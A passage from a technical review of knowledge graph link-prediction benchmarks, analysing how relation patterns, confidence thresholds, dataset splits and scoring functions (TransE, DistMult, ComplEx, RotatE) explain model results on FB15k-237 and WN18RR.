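Kim and Kim count combinations of relations, so those thirty rules would add thirty. They also set no minimum confidence and include any combination with at least one pattern instance. However, they break the totals down by number of instances, which makes it possible to see how many patterns would remain under a stricter minimum:

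| Minimum pattern instances | FB15k-237: symmetry | Inversion | Composition | WN18RR: symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 280 | 5,873 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| 11 | 34 | 142 | 2,039 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 101 | 24 | 59 | 600 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 7 | 8 | 111 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the composition patterns, 65.3% in FB15k-237 and 88.6% in WN18RR have ten instances or fewer. In FB15k-237, 1,546 of them have exactly one.

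The one-instance patterns are weaker evidence than they may seem. Kim and Kim count each direction of a symmetric pair separately, so two different entities linked both ways give two instances. A symmetric pattern with one instance must therefore come from one triple that links an entity to itself. Six of the 44 symmetric patterns in FB15k-237, including those for film/genre and people/person/profession, are of this kind and would disappear under object identity.

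The inversion patterns in WN18RR are also accidental. The most frequent has 38 instances, in which one word sense is the hypernym of another and an also_see link runs the other way. In another 17 cases, a hypernym triple reverses a derivationally_related_form triple. If this pattern were used as a rule to predict hypernyms from the 29,715 derivationally related pairs, its confidence would be 0.0006. WN18RR thus has ten inversion patterns by one definition and none by the other.

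For composition, the breakdown of patterns into bands by number of instances is more informative than the totals. The 35 patterns in WN18RR would have only 557 instances in total even if each had the most its band allows, compared with 86,835 training triples. The patterns in FB15k-237 have at least 182,000 instances, counting the fewest each band allows. Several instances can share a conclusion, so 182,000 is not a count of triples, but the difference is far too large to result from the sizes of the datasets. These counts are hard to reconcile with the claim that composition is a main pattern of WN18RR.

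Two of Kim and Kim's definitions affect this comparison. They list compositions of a relation with itself separately, as transitive patterns. FB15k-237 has 49 of these and WN18RR has six. Three of the six have between 101 and 1,000 instances, so WN18RR contains more composition in the broad sense than the count of 35 patterns reflects. Clusters of mutually linked words would produce such instances, as in the three-word example above. Kim and Kim also separate compositions whose conclusion points back from the end of the chain to its start. FB15k-237 has 4,494 of these and WN18RR has 30, none with more than ten instances.

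The two papers' counts of antisymmetric relations are harder to reconcile. Kim and Kim report 11 antisymmetric patterns in WN18RR, which makes sense if a relation qualifies when even one of its triples lacks a reverse. But they report only 57 in FB15k-237, where *Bringing Light Into the Dark* found 205 relations whose triples lack a reverse at least 97% of the time. All 205 should pass the looser test, so Kim and Kim must have applied some further condition.

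### Four compositions at four thresholds

Kim and Kim give both counts for four compositions in FB15k-237:

| Rule | Pattern instances | Body instances | Confidence | Passes 0.97 | Passes 0.7 | Passes 0.4 | Passes 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| place_of_birth, location/country ⇒ nationality | 1,082 | 1,422 | 0.761 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| actor/film, film/country ⇒ nationality | 5,033 | 11,659 | 0.432 | no | no | yes | yes |
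| film/written_by, actor/film ⇒ film/prequel | 13 | 74 | 0.176 | no | no | no | yes |
| film/director, film/prequel ⇒ actor/film | 22 | 1,895 | 0.012 | no | no | no | no |

None of the four passes at 0.97. The first is the birthplace rule, and the second infers actors' nationality from their films. According to the third, if the writer of a film acted in another film, that other film is its prequel. According to the fourth, the director of a film acted in its prequel. (The counts for the last two may have changed places in the paper. A body that requires a recorded prequel should fit far fewer cases than one that requires only a writer who also acts.)

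A threshold of 0.7 seems sensible here because it keeps the birthplace rule and excludes the two prequel rules. It also excludes the rule about actors and films, which has almost five times as many pattern instances as the birthplace rule. Kim and Kim call the birthplace and actor rules universal, meaning that their conclusions are generally correct, and the two prequel rules local, meaning that they hold only in some cases. But "universal" describes the actor rule poorly, since its confidence is only 0.432. Many actors appear in foreign films, so a good part of the missing conclusions must be false.

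A confidence threshold alone also doesn't filter out rules with hardly any evidence. A rule with one body instance whose conclusion is in the graph has a confidence of 1/1 = 1. It passes every threshold, while the birthplace rule, with more than a thousand correct cases, fails at 0.97. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* mentions thresholds for both support and confidence but gives a value only for confidence, so it is unclear how many of the 147 composite relations depend on a rule with very few cases.

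One simple remedy is to set a minimum support; AnyBURL normally requires two correct predictions. Another is to add a constant to the number of body instances before dividing. AnyBURL adds five, so one correct prediction out of one gives a confidence of 1/6, or 0.17, and two out of two give 0.29. The birthplace rule's confidence falls only from 0.761 to 0.758.

### Why symmetric relations fail at 0.97

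Even a relation that is symmetric without exception can fail a strict threshold. WN18RR shows this clearly, because Kim and Kim's instances for its symmetric relations can be divided by the number of training triples:

| Relation | Symmetric instances | Training triples | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| derivationally_related_form | 27,701 | 29,715 | 0.932 |
| verb_group | 1,060 | 1,138 | 0.931 |
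| similar_to | 74 | 80 | 0.925 |
| also_see | 828 | 1,299 | 0.637 |

The first three relations have 30,933 training triples in total, matching the figure from Akrami and colleagues. None of the four reaches 0.97.

The reason is the random split. As in WN18, the training set holds 93.4% of the triples, so even a fully symmetric relation should reach a confidence of only about 0.934 on training data. The first three confidences almost exactly match this figure, so these relations are probably symmetric throughout the dataset. For the remaining relation, also_see, only about two thirds of the links have a reverse, even after allowing for the split.

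This helps to settle which triples *Bringing Light Into the Dark* counted, since its section on patterns doesn't say which sets it used. The paper reports three symmetric relations in WN18RR at a 97% threshold, which would be impossible on the training set alone. It must have included the validation and test triples, most likely by combining all three sets. It also reports seven antisymmetric relations, which leaves one of the eleven relations unclassified, presumably also_see.

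The loss is greater in FB15k-237, and combining the training, validation and test sets does not recover it. FB15k, the dataset from which FB15k-237 was built, has 81.6% of its triples in the training set. For a relation that FB15k records in both directions, the reverse of a training triple is therefore also in training about 82% of the time. Otherwise, the reverse was in the validation or test set, and Toutanova and Chen's direct-link filter deleted it. A perfectly symmetric relation should therefore have a confidence of about 0.82.

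That probably explains why *Bringing Light Into the Dark* found only three symmetric relations in FB15k-237. Kim and Kim judged a sample of patterns by their meaning and considered twelve of the dataset's symmetric relations universal, including marriage, friendship and the relation between adjoining places. The low count reflects the filter as well as Freebase. Because of the same loss, a search for inverses at 97% confidence would miss the surviving pair of relations between institutions and their campuses.

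The threshold in Dettmers and colleagues' inverse model already allows for the split into training, validation and test sets. For WN18RR it is 0.924, and three of the four relations pass, though similar_to passes by only 0.001. For FB15k-237 the suitable threshold is still FB15k's 0.81, because the split was made on FB15k. Computing the threshold from FB15k-237's own sets would give 0.87, which is too high for a typical fully symmetric relation to pass.

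A strict confidence threshold on training data also favours rules with few body instances and can remove well-supported ones. Suppose a composition rule has no exceptions in FB15k. If it has one body instance in the FB15k-237 training set, there is about an 82% chance that the conclusion is there too, in which case the rule gets a confidence of 1. With ten body instances, the chance that all ten conclusions are there is only about 13%, and a single missing one lowers the confidence to 0.9. With hundreds of body instances, the rule will almost certainly fall below a threshold of 0.97.

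### What a threshold can mean in an incomplete graph

For rules that predict triples, missing facts can only make a correct conclusion look wrong. If the triples in the graph are accurate, the standard confidence is therefore a lower bound on the share of body instances with a true conclusion. A rule with a confidence of 0.97 is right in at least 97% of the cases counted, but one with a confidence of 0.43 could be right in 43% of them or many more, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell which.

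For antisymmetry, by contrast, missing facts raise the confidence. An antisymmetry rule predicts that the reverse triple is false, so every absent reverse counts as a success, whether the fact is false or merely missing. If Freebase recorded a friendship in one direction only, the omission would raise the confidence that friendship is antisymmetric. The 205 relations counted as antisymmetric in FB15k-237 are those whose reverse triples are almost always absent, and some of them may be antisymmetric only in the data.

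To address the problem, Kim and Kim read symmetry and inversion patterns and sorted them by hand into universal and local ones. The patterns came from WN18RR, a random sample of 40 patterns from FB15k-237, and YAGO3-10, a larger dataset about people, places and organizations. No pattern with ten instances or fewer was universal, which is evidence for setting the minimum support at about ten instances, at least for these two kinds of pattern. They did not sort compositions this way.

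Above ten instances, frequency is a poor guide to whether a pattern is universal or local. In FB15k-237, marriage is universal with 342 symmetric instances, while a relation for works nominated for awards is local with 592, so a minimum support of 500 would drop the universal pattern and keep the local one. In WN18RR, similar_to is universal with only 74 instances. In YAGO3-10, isLocatedIn has 5,742 symmetric instances, although one place being in another doesn't generally imply the reverse. Confidence is more useful than support here because it also counts the isLocatedIn triples without a reverse.

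Thresholds have a different effect when the aim is to answer test questions. Eiter and colleagues ran AnyBURL for an hour and then kept only the best 1% of its rules, ranked either by support or by a measure of confidence. The table shows how many of the correct answers the remaining rules could produce at any rank:

| Best 1% of rules by | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 71.9% | 89.0% |
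| PCA confidence | 6.2% | 15.1% |

The rules with high PCA confidence ranked the correct answer very well when they produced it, but they seldom applied to a question. Ranking by standard confidence also gave much worse predictions than ranking by support. A list of the most reliable rules can therefore leave out most of the rules that answer questions. These rule sets include rules with named entities, so the percentages do not measure symmetry, inversion or composition separately.

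Programs that predict links with rules therefore don't need a high threshold. They can keep the weak rules and use confidence to order the answers. Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe two common ways to score an answer that several rules predict. One takes the highest confidence among the rules. The other, called noisy-or, treats the rules as independent and calculates the probability that at least one of them is right:

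score = 1 − (1 − c1)(1 − c2)…(1 − cn),

where c1 to cn are the confidences of the rules. If an actor was born in the United States and has appeared in an American film, both nationality rules from Kim and Kim's table predict USA. The first method gives a score of 0.761. Noisy-or gives 1 − 0.239 × 0.568, or about 0.86, though this may be too high, because people often act in films from the country of their birth and the two rules are then not independent.

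If the actor's birthplace is missing, only the rule about films applies. The triple it predicts is absent from the graph in more than half of cases. A threshold of 0.97 or 0.7 would therefore exclude the rule from the patterns of FB15k-237, even though it may still rank the correct country first.

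## Which test questions each pattern can answer

Models are scored on test triples, so counting the relations that follow a pattern can mislead. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* found three symmetric relations in each benchmark. In WN18RR, about a third of the test triples have their reverse in the training set, while in FB15k-237 none do, because the direct-link filter removed them. The same paper counts 147 of the 237 relations in FB15k-237 as composite, but reliable two-step rules reach only about 14% of the test questions.

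The FB15k-237 test set still contains triples of symmetric relations. If FB15k contained a fact in both directions, the test triple survived the filter only when its reverse was also outside the training set, which happens about 18% of the time in a random split. Rossi and colleagues grouped test triples by the properties of their relations, calling a relation symmetric if more than half of its training triples also hold in reverse. All the models they tested did very badly on the symmetric relations of FB15k-237, possibly, they suggest, because the reverse triples are missing. A low score on that group therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to learn symmetry.

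### Test triples with a link or path in training

In *LineaRE*, Peng and Zhang sorted each test triple (h, r, t) by what the training set contains between its two entities:

- Symmetry: the training set contains (t, r, h).
- Inversion: it contains (t, r′, h), where r′ is a different relation.
- Composition: a path of two or three steps leads from h to t.
- Others: none of these.

| Dataset | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition | Others |
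|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 21.74% | 72.22% | 3.0% | 3.04% |
| WN18RR | 34.65% | 0.29% | 8.33% | 56.73% |
| FB15k | 7.34% | 70.22% | 22.37% | 0.06% |
| FB15k-237 | 0% | 0% | 90.40% | 9.60% |

Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so a triple with both a reversed link and a longer path must be counted only once, presumably under the reversed link. For WN18RR, the percentages correspond to 1,086, 9, 261 and 1,778 triples.

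The inversion column seems to include any reversed link, whether or not the two relations are inverses. In WN18, symmetry and inversion together make up 93.96% of the test triples, close to the 94.0% that Toutanova and Chen found to have a direct link of any kind. WN18RR has no inverse relations left, so its nine "inversion" triples are probably coincidences, like the few hypernym triples that reverse a derivationally related pair.

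Two relations account for most of the WN18RR row. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues (2024), in *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs*, count 1,251 hypernym triples and 1,074 derivationally_related_form triples in the test set, while the third-largest relation has only 253. About 93% of the derivationally related pairs should have their reverse in training, so this relation supplies roughly 1,000 of the 1,086 symmetric cases. The hypernym triples are much harder to predict with any of the three patterns, because hypernym runs in one direction, its inverse relation was removed, and the graph seldom links an entity directly to its hypernym's hypernym.

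### Why 90.40% is an upper bound for composition

For FB15k-237, the composition column includes every test triple whose entities have a path between them, even when that path is poor evidence for the relation. The path from Barack Obama to the USA through Honolulu is good evidence for (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). But Obama also won the Nobel Peace Prize, and if the graph links the prize to Norway, an equally short path connects him to Norway, though it is poor evidence of his nationality.

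Such paths are very common because the graph is dense. *R-GCN* (2022) reports that the average entity in FB15k-237 has 37.52 links and the best-connected one has 7,614. If every step led to 37.5 new entities, two steps would reach about 1,400 entities and three about 53,000, more than three times the number in the dataset. Paths that run only forwards have about half as many links at each step, but three steps would still reach about 6,500 entities, nearly half the dataset. These figures are rough because neighbourhoods overlap and a few hubs hold a large share of the links. In WN18RR, where a word has 4.2 links on average, the same calculation gives about 76 of the 40,943 words after three steps.

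FB15k-237 is so dense that many wrong answers must also lie within three steps of the entity in the question. The 90.40% would be more informative alongside the corresponding share for wrong answers. If that share were 85%, for example, the existence of a path would barely help a model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A path can support a prediction only if the same sequence of relations also connects other pairs of entities. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (2017) introduced MINERVA, a program that answers questions by walking through the graph. The paper points out that WN18RR, with only 11 relations, allows few different sequences. FB15k-237 has about 49 possible sequences of three relations for every training triple, so many of those that occur will be too rare to learn from. Others are common but unreliable, like Kim and Kim's rule about directors and prequels.

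A path may also help with only one of a triple's two questions. The birthplace rule gives a single answer to (Barack Obama, nationality, ?), but for (?, nationality, USA) it gives everyone born in the United States. Peng and Zhang count triples rather than questions, so they would count this triple in full.

### Test questions that a reliable rule can answer

Meilicke, Fink and colleagues made a stricter count in *Fine-grained Evaluation of Rule- and Embedding-based Systems for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2018). Their program, RuleN, learned rules with one or two triples in the body and could use relations in reverse. They discarded every rule with a confidence below 0.5. For each test question, they applied the remaining rules from the most to the least confident and labelled the question with the type of the first rule that produced the correct entity. If no rule did, they labelled it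 "uncovered".

They call a one-step rule an equivalence if it holds about equally well in both directions, with confidences no more than 0.05 apart. Equivalences include inverse relations, such as hypernym and hyponym, and near-duplicates. The other one-step rules hold mainly in one direction. For example, a country's capital is a city in that country, but most cities aren't capitals.

| Dataset | Symmetry | Equivalence | Other one-step rules | Two-step rules | Uncovered |
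|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 21.4% | 72.5% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |
| FB15k | 7.2% | 60% | 6.8% | 7.3% | 18.4% |
| FB15k-237 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

On WN18, the two methods agree to within half a percentage point for symmetry and inversion, because nearly every reversed link there belongs to a rule with hardly any exceptions. They differ widely for composition, where the share of test questions the pattern can answer falls from 22.37% to 7.3% in FB15k and from 90.40% to 14% in FB15k-237.

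Three-step paths, which Meilicke and colleagues left out, account for less than half of the difference. Meilicke and colleagues report that 69% of the uncovered questions in FB15k-237 concern entities two steps apart. If the covered questions are included, about 73% of all questions have a two-step path between the entity in the question and the correct answer. A rule with a confidence of at least 0.5 finds the answer to fewer than one in five of these.

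The 14% depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the birthplace rule would pass but the rule that infers nationality from an actor's films would not, so a question that only the second rule can answer counts as uncovered. Meilicke and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or longer rules may answer uncovered questions.

With its full set of rules, including weak ones and ones that always predict the same entity, RuleN ranked the correct answer first for 48.7% of the covered questions in FB15k-237 and 13.2% of the uncovered ones. Because there are so many more uncovered questions, they contribute about 11.4 percentage points to its overall Hits@1 of 18.2%, while the covered ones contribute only about 6.8. Coverage doesn't guarantee that the correct answer ranks first, since the confident rule must produce the correct entity but may also produce several others.

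Any kind of one-step rule can lower scores on FB15k-237, as learned symmetry can. Meilicke and colleagues give the example of the test question "Who murdered John?" If the training set contains many murders by relatives, a one-step rule may suggest John's relatives, but the direct-link filter rules out any answer that the training set already links to John. When the researchers removed all one-step rules from AMIE, its Hits@10 on FB15k-237 rose by roughly 2%.

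Another way to judge the paths is to let them answer the questions alone. Rossi and colleagues built a simple program that does this in three steps:

1. For each relation, it counts the sequences of relations that connect the head and tail of its training triples.
2. It gives a sequence more weight if it often occurs with that relation and seldom with others.
3. For a test question, it ranks each candidate by how closely the paths that lead to it resemble the relation's usual ones.

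They ran it on 512 test triples from each dataset, with paths of one or two steps. Its Hits@1 was 93.55% on WN18, 50.49% on FB15k, 36.33% on WN18RR and 10.45% on FB15k-237, where RotatE's is 24.1%. Adding three-step paths or combining the evidence better might raise the 10.45%, but it is far below 90.40%. In a separate analysis that included three-step paths, a significant share of the test triples in both FB15k-237 and WN18RR had paths very unlike the usual ones for their relation.

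For WN18RR, however, the 8.33% that Peng and Zhang report for composition in *LineaRE* may be too low. The University of Mannheim's 2018 web page for Meilicke and colleagues' paper adds results for this dataset, including a Hits@10 of 53.6% for RuleN. It also confirms that the equivalence questions are gone and the symmetry questions remain. At most 34.94% of the test triples have a reversed link, so RuleN must have answered at least 18.6% of the questions in some other way. According to the page, three-step rules produced most of the correct answers to uncovered questions, which implies that at least 9% of the test triples have a path of two or three steps.

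The most likely explanation is that Peng and Zhang followed paths only forwards, while RuleN also followed them backwards. If so, some of the 56.73% of test triples under "others" would have a path. Anyone who repeats the count should state which directions it allows.

### What reversing triples alone earns on WN18RR

The symmetry share converts almost directly into a score for a program that is given a list of the symmetric relations and only reverses training triples. The program can answer both questions about a test triple whose reverse is in the training set, but it gets the full score only if it ranks no other match above the correct one.

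The filter nearly always ensures this. Suppose WordNet links the verb "invent" to both "inventor" and "invention" through derivationally_related_form, in both directions, and the test triple is (invent, derivationally_related_form, inventor). To answer (invent, derivationally_related_form, ?), the program finds the two training triples that end in "invent" and reverses them, which gives "inventor" and "invention" as candidates. The triple from "invent" to "invention" is also somewhere in the dataset, so the filter removes "invention" as another known answer, and "inventor" ranks first.

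A wrong match can remain only if the dataset records its link in just one direction. Among the symmetric relations of WN18RR, this is common only for also_see. Peng and Zhang count 1,086 test triples with symmetric relations, and Akrami and colleagues count 1,052 without also_see, so also_see probably accounts for only 34.

The expected score is then a short calculation. If every match ranks first and the program orders the entities at random for all other questions,

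Hits@1 = (2 × 1,086) / 6,268 ≈ 0.347.

The random orderings add almost nothing to MRR or Hits@10, so both also come to about 0.347. With 40,943 entities, the average of 1/rank for a random position is about 0.0003. If none of the 34 doubtful triples gave a correct first answer, Hits@1 would still be 0.336. The inverse model's published scores, 0.35 on all three measures, agree with this calculation.

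The path program's Hits@1 of 36.33% on WN18RR is less than two points higher, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of 512 triples. Two-step paths therefore seem to add little to direct links.

RotatE has a Hits@1 of 42.8% on WN18RR, and reversing triples alone would achieve about four fifths of that. If RotatE answers all the reversible questions correctly, it ranks the right entity first for only about 12% of the others, and its MRR on them is about 0.20, compared with 0.476 overall. Two models that both handle symmetry well can differ only on the remaining 65% of the test set, where a gain of 0.03 in MRR would raise the overall MRR by only about 0.02.

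### Test words that are missing from the training set

Some of the remaining questions in WN18RR are nearly impossible because they involve entities that never occur in the training set. A user pointed this out in *About WN18RR*, a discussion on the GitHub page that hosts the dataset's code, and the maintainer confirmed that the test set has 212 such entities. AmpliGraph, a software library for link prediction, gives a count of 209, in 210 test triples (6.7% of the test set). The validation set has 198 unseen entities, also in 210 triples.

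Removing inverse relations probably caused this. A word with a single link had two triples in WN18, one in each direction. If WN18RR kept the triple in the test set and dropped the one in the training set, the word lost its only training triple.

No pattern can answer a question about a word that is missing from the training set, because every rule needs at least one training triple that contains the word. All 210 triples must therefore belong to the 1,778 that Peng and Zhang list under "others", and they make up nearly an eighth of that group. An embedding model has no data from which to learn the word's vector, so the vector keeps roughly its random starting values. The model can still guess a common hypernym if the question gives the unseen word and asks for its hypernym, but it has no positive evidence for the unseen word if that word is the answer.

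The maintainer left the dataset unchanged because other papers had already used it, and advised researchers to treat these triples like any others and expect random ranks. He argued that scores would be a little low but still comparable. They are comparable only if everyone keeps the triples, and AmpliGraph has an option to remove them. If a model scores zero on these triples, removing them multiplies its overall scores by 3,134/2,924, or about 1.07. RotatE's MRR could rise from 0.476 to as much as 0.510 without any change to the model, which is higher than 0.506, the best result in Kim and Kim's comparison of 22 models.

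## Why some models suit one benchmark better than the other

TransE and RotatE score almost the same on FB15k-237, but RotatE's MRR is nearly twice as high on WN18RR. Each model has a scoring function, a formula that rates how plausible a triple is, and Sun and colleagues attribute such differences to the relation patterns this function can represent. A few lines of algebra show which patterns each model can represent, but this explains less of the scores than they suggest.

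### Four scoring functions

In the formulas below, h, r and t are the vectors for a triple's head, relation and tail, and ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v. A higher score means a more plausible triple.

TransE, the model from Bordes and colleagues' 2013 paper, treats a relation as a shift from one point to another:

score = −‖h + r − t‖.

The best possible score is 0, which a triple reaches when t = h + r. The patterns follow by substitution:

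- Symmetry: if t = h + r and h = t + r, then h = h + 2r, so r = 0 and t = h.
- Antisymmetry: if r is not 0, then t + r = h + 2r, which differs from h, so the reverse triple scores worse.
- Inversion: if y = x + r1 and x = y + r2, then r2 = −r1.
- Composition: if y = x + r1 and z = y + r2, then z = x + r1 + r2, so r3 = r1 + r2.

TransE can make a relation symmetric only by setting its vector to zero. This puts the related entities at the same point and gives all symmetric relations the same vector.

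DistMult multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

score = h_1 r_1 t_1 + h_2 r_2 t_2 + … + h_k r_k t_k.

The order of multiplication makes no difference in DistMult, so (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) always get the same score. The model therefore treats every relation as symmetric and can't represent antisymmetric ones. It also can't represent inverse relations in any useful sense, because it can't distinguish a hypernym from a hyponym. Composition fails because h and r determine only a direction for t, and t scores higher the further it lies in that direction. This leaves no definite starting point for a second step, whereas in TransE h and r determine one best position for t, and the next step can start from there.

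ComplEx uses the same product with complex numbers, which have the form a + bi. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi, written with a bar, and ComplEx applies it to the tail:

score = the real part of h_1 r_1 t̄_1 + h_2 r_2 t̄_2 + … + h_k r_k t̄_k.

A complex number and its conjugate have the same real part, so t r h̄ has the same real part as h r̄ t̄. Reversing a triple therefore has the same effect as conjugating r. A relation is symmetric if r is real, because then r̄ = r. It is antisymmetric if r is purely imaginary, because then r̄ = −r and the score changes sign. The inverse of r1 is r2 = r̄1. Composition fails as it does in DistMult. (*Bringing Light Into the Dark* attributes ComplEx's sense of direction to a product that depends on order, but multiplication of complex numbers doesn't depend on order. The conjugate is what makes the difference.)

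RotatE also uses complex numbers, but it fixes the size of each r_i at 1. Multiplying h_i by r_i then rotates it around the origin by some angle θ_i. With ∘ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the formula is

score = −‖h ∘ r − t‖.

- Symmetry: if t = h ∘ r and h = t ∘ r, then each r_i² = 1, so every angle is 0° or 180°.
- Antisymmetry: at least one angle has some other value.
- Inversion: r2 has the opposite angles to r1.
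- Composition: the angles add up, so θ3 = θ1 + θ2 in each coordinate.

The half turn solves TransE's problem with symmetry, because it takes h to a different point and then back again.

RotatE adds angles and TransE adds shifts, so both lose the order of the steps in a composition. Your mother's father and your father's mother are different people, but the "mother" and "father" steps add up to the same total in either order. If either model fitted the facts exactly, it would put both grandparents at the same point.

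| Model | Symmetry | Antisymmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DistMult | yes | no | no | no |
| ComplEx | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RotatE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These results assume a perfect fit, which no model achieves on real data. TransE and RotatE have one best position for the tail, given a head and relation. Malia and Natasha Obama both complete (Barack Obama, parent, ?), so a perfect fit would put them at the same point. By the count in *LineaRE*, only about 1% of the test triples in either benchmark belong to one-to-one relations. Training can fit the rest only approximately, and the algebra describes only what that approximate fit tends towards.

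### How TransE loses points on WN18RR

The clearest comparison of the four models comes from Peng and Zhang, who used the same training method for all of them and chose settings from the same ranges:

| Model | FB15k-237: MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 | WN18RR: MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.334 | 23.8% | 52.3% | 0.242 | 4.2% | 54.1% |
| DistMult | 0.311 | 22.5% | 48.5% | 0.439 | 40.7% | 50.2% |
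| ComplEx | 0.313 | 22.7% | 48.6% | 0.466 | 43.8% | 52.6% |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 24.1% | 53.3% | 0.476 | 42.8% | 57.1% |

(The RotatE scores match Sun and colleagues' in every figure, so Peng and Zhang may have copied them.)

TransE and RotatE make a good test of symmetry because, as Sun and colleagues prove, RotatE can imitate TransE as closely as one likes. Roughly, it does this by keeping all its angles small, since a short arc of a circle is almost a straight line. The two models' MRRs differ by 0.004 on FB15k-237, where no test triple has a reversed triple to look up, and by 0.234 on WN18RR, where about a third do.

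Symmetry matters, but TransE's WN18RR scores in the table are still puzzling. Its Hits@10 is only three points below RotatE's, while its Hits@1 is almost 39 points lower. TransE often ranks the right answer in the top ten but hardly ever ranks it first.

The zero vector explains this. For a symmetric relation with r = 0, the triple (h, r, h) has the score −‖h + 0 − h‖ = 0, which no other triple can beat. For the query (start, verb_group, ?), TransE therefore ranks "start" first. The filter doesn't remove that answer because (start, verb_group, start) isn't in the dataset, so "begin" can rank second at best.

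Peng and Zhang checked this by excluding the entity in the question from the list of possible answers. TransE's Hits@1 rose from 4.2% to 31.3%, which closed about 70% of the gap to RotatE. Two refinements of TransE also improved, with TransH rising from 4.4% to 31.6% and TransD from 6.2% to 32.4%.

They don't report the new MRR, but the other figures limit it to a narrow range. Each answer that moved up to first place was second before, so its 1/rank rose by 0.5. This happened for 27.1% of the questions, which raises the MRR by about 0.135, to 0.38. The remaining answers can have moved up at most one place, and given the published Hits@3 and Hits@10, they can't have raised the MRR above about 0.41, which is still below RotatE's 0.476.

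More than half of the reported gap in MRR therefore comes from a single wrong candidate, the query entity itself, which one line of code could exclude. TransE had learned which words belong together and placed them close to each other, but it could not represent the fact that a word isn't its own partner. The comparison slightly favors TransE, because the query entity was not excluded for RotatE. Excluding it also assumes that nothing is related to itself, which is false for a few triples in FB15k-237.

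Even with the bar, TransE's Hits@1 is below the roughly 35% that a program could score on WN18RR by only reversing training triples. The zero vector probably explains part of this shortfall too. If "begin" is close to "start" because of verb_group, and close to some noun because of derivationally_related_form, TransE cannot distinguish which of the two neighbours answers a question about verb_group.

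Peng and Zhang's model, LineaRE, avoids the zero vector without using complex numbers. It gives each relation two weight vectors, w1 and w2, and a shift b, and fits w1 ∘ h + b = w2 ∘ t. When both weights equal 1, this is TransE. When w1 = −w2, the equation fixes the sum of h and t (up to the weights), so they can swap places without having to be equal. LineaRE's MRR is 0.495 on WN18RR, 0.253 higher than TransE's, and 0.357 on FB15k-237, only 0.023 higher.

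### Why DistMult gets away without direction

In Peng and Zhang's results on FB15k-237, DistMult's MRR is only 0.002 below that of ComplEx, which can represent direction. By the reasoning above, DistMult should have failed on this benchmark, because most of the relations run in only one direction.

Sun and colleagues saw the same surprising result on FB15k and explained it by entity types. DistMult gives (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) the same score, although the second triple is absurd. This mistake doesn't hurt its ranking results, because the answer to (Obama, nationality, ?) must be a country and nothing in the graph has Obama as its nationality. Treating the relation as symmetric therefore adds no wrong candidates that compete with the right answer. The explanation should also hold for FB15k-237, whose relations all come from FB15k, but it would not cover relations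 between entities of the same type, such as a film and its prequel.

Most relations in WordNet are of that kind, because every entity is a word sense. Suppose the training set contains (sugar maple, hypernym, maple) and the test question is (maple, hypernym, ?), with "tree" as the correct answer. DistMult has learned a high score for the training triple, and it gives the same score to the reversed triple. "Sugar maple" and every other kind of maple can therefore rank above "tree". The filter does not remove them, because triples such as (maple, hypernym, sugar maple) are false and not in the dataset.

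The effect is clear on WN18, where Peng and Zhang report a Hits@1 of 69.4% for DistMult and 94.5% for ComplEx. Their Hits@10 scores are almost equal, at 94.9% and 95.3%, so when DistMult didn't rank the right word first, it usually still ranked it in the top ten. On WN18RR the difference in Hits@1 shrinks to about three points, probably because removing the hyponym relation made the hypernym questions hard for both models, and confusing the direction does little to lower a model's score on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

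### How much depends on training

Sun and colleagues also wrote that TransE does really well on FB15k-237 because it can infer composition, and that ComplEx does not because it can't. They were explaining scores from earlier papers, 0.294 for TransE and 0.247 for ComplEx. When they trained both models by their own method, TransE reached 0.332 and ComplEx 0.319, so most of the gap disappeared.

Their method changes how the model learns from false triples. A knowledge graph contains only facts, so programs make false triples for contrast, usually by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity. Most of these are absurd, and a half-trained model already rejects them and learns nothing more from them. Sun and colleagues therefore give more weight to the false triples that the model currently finds plausible, a technique they call self-adversarial negative sampling. It had a much larger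 effect on FB15k-237 than the choice between shifts and rotations:

| MRR on FB15k-237 | All false triples weighted equally | More weight on plausible ones |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.297 | 0.332 |
| RotatE | 0.297 | 0.338 |

TuckER's score is harder to reconcile with the view that doing well on FB15k-237 depends on composition. TuckER multiplies every coordinate of h with every coordinate of r and of t, then adds up the products using a shared table of weights. *Geometry Interaction Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the models that can't represent composition, yet gives it an MRR of 0.358 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.338 for RotatE. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that composition is useless, only that a model can beat RotatE on this benchmark without it.

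*Bringing Light Into the Dark*, the largest study of training choices, combined 21 scoring functions with different loss functions and ways of choosing false triples, with or without a reversed copy of every training triple. It tested more than 1,000 combinations over four datasets and searched for good settings for each one, for up to 24 hours or 100 trials. No combination was best on all four datasets. DistMult did surprisingly well on FB15k-237, but only with one setup, in which training compares the correct tail with all other entities at once.

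On WN18RR, the study's best TransE reached a Hits@10 of 56.98%, almost the same as the 57.1% that Sun and colleagues had published for RotatE. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* calls this result impressive and asks whether the field needs so many scoring functions. The result is weaker evidence against the algebraic explanation than it looks, because better training also raised RotatE, to 60.09%, and the gap between the two models stayed at about three points, as in Peng and Zhang's results. Hits@10 is also the measure that shows TransE's weakness least, because when the model ranks the query word itself first, that word takes up only one of the ten places.

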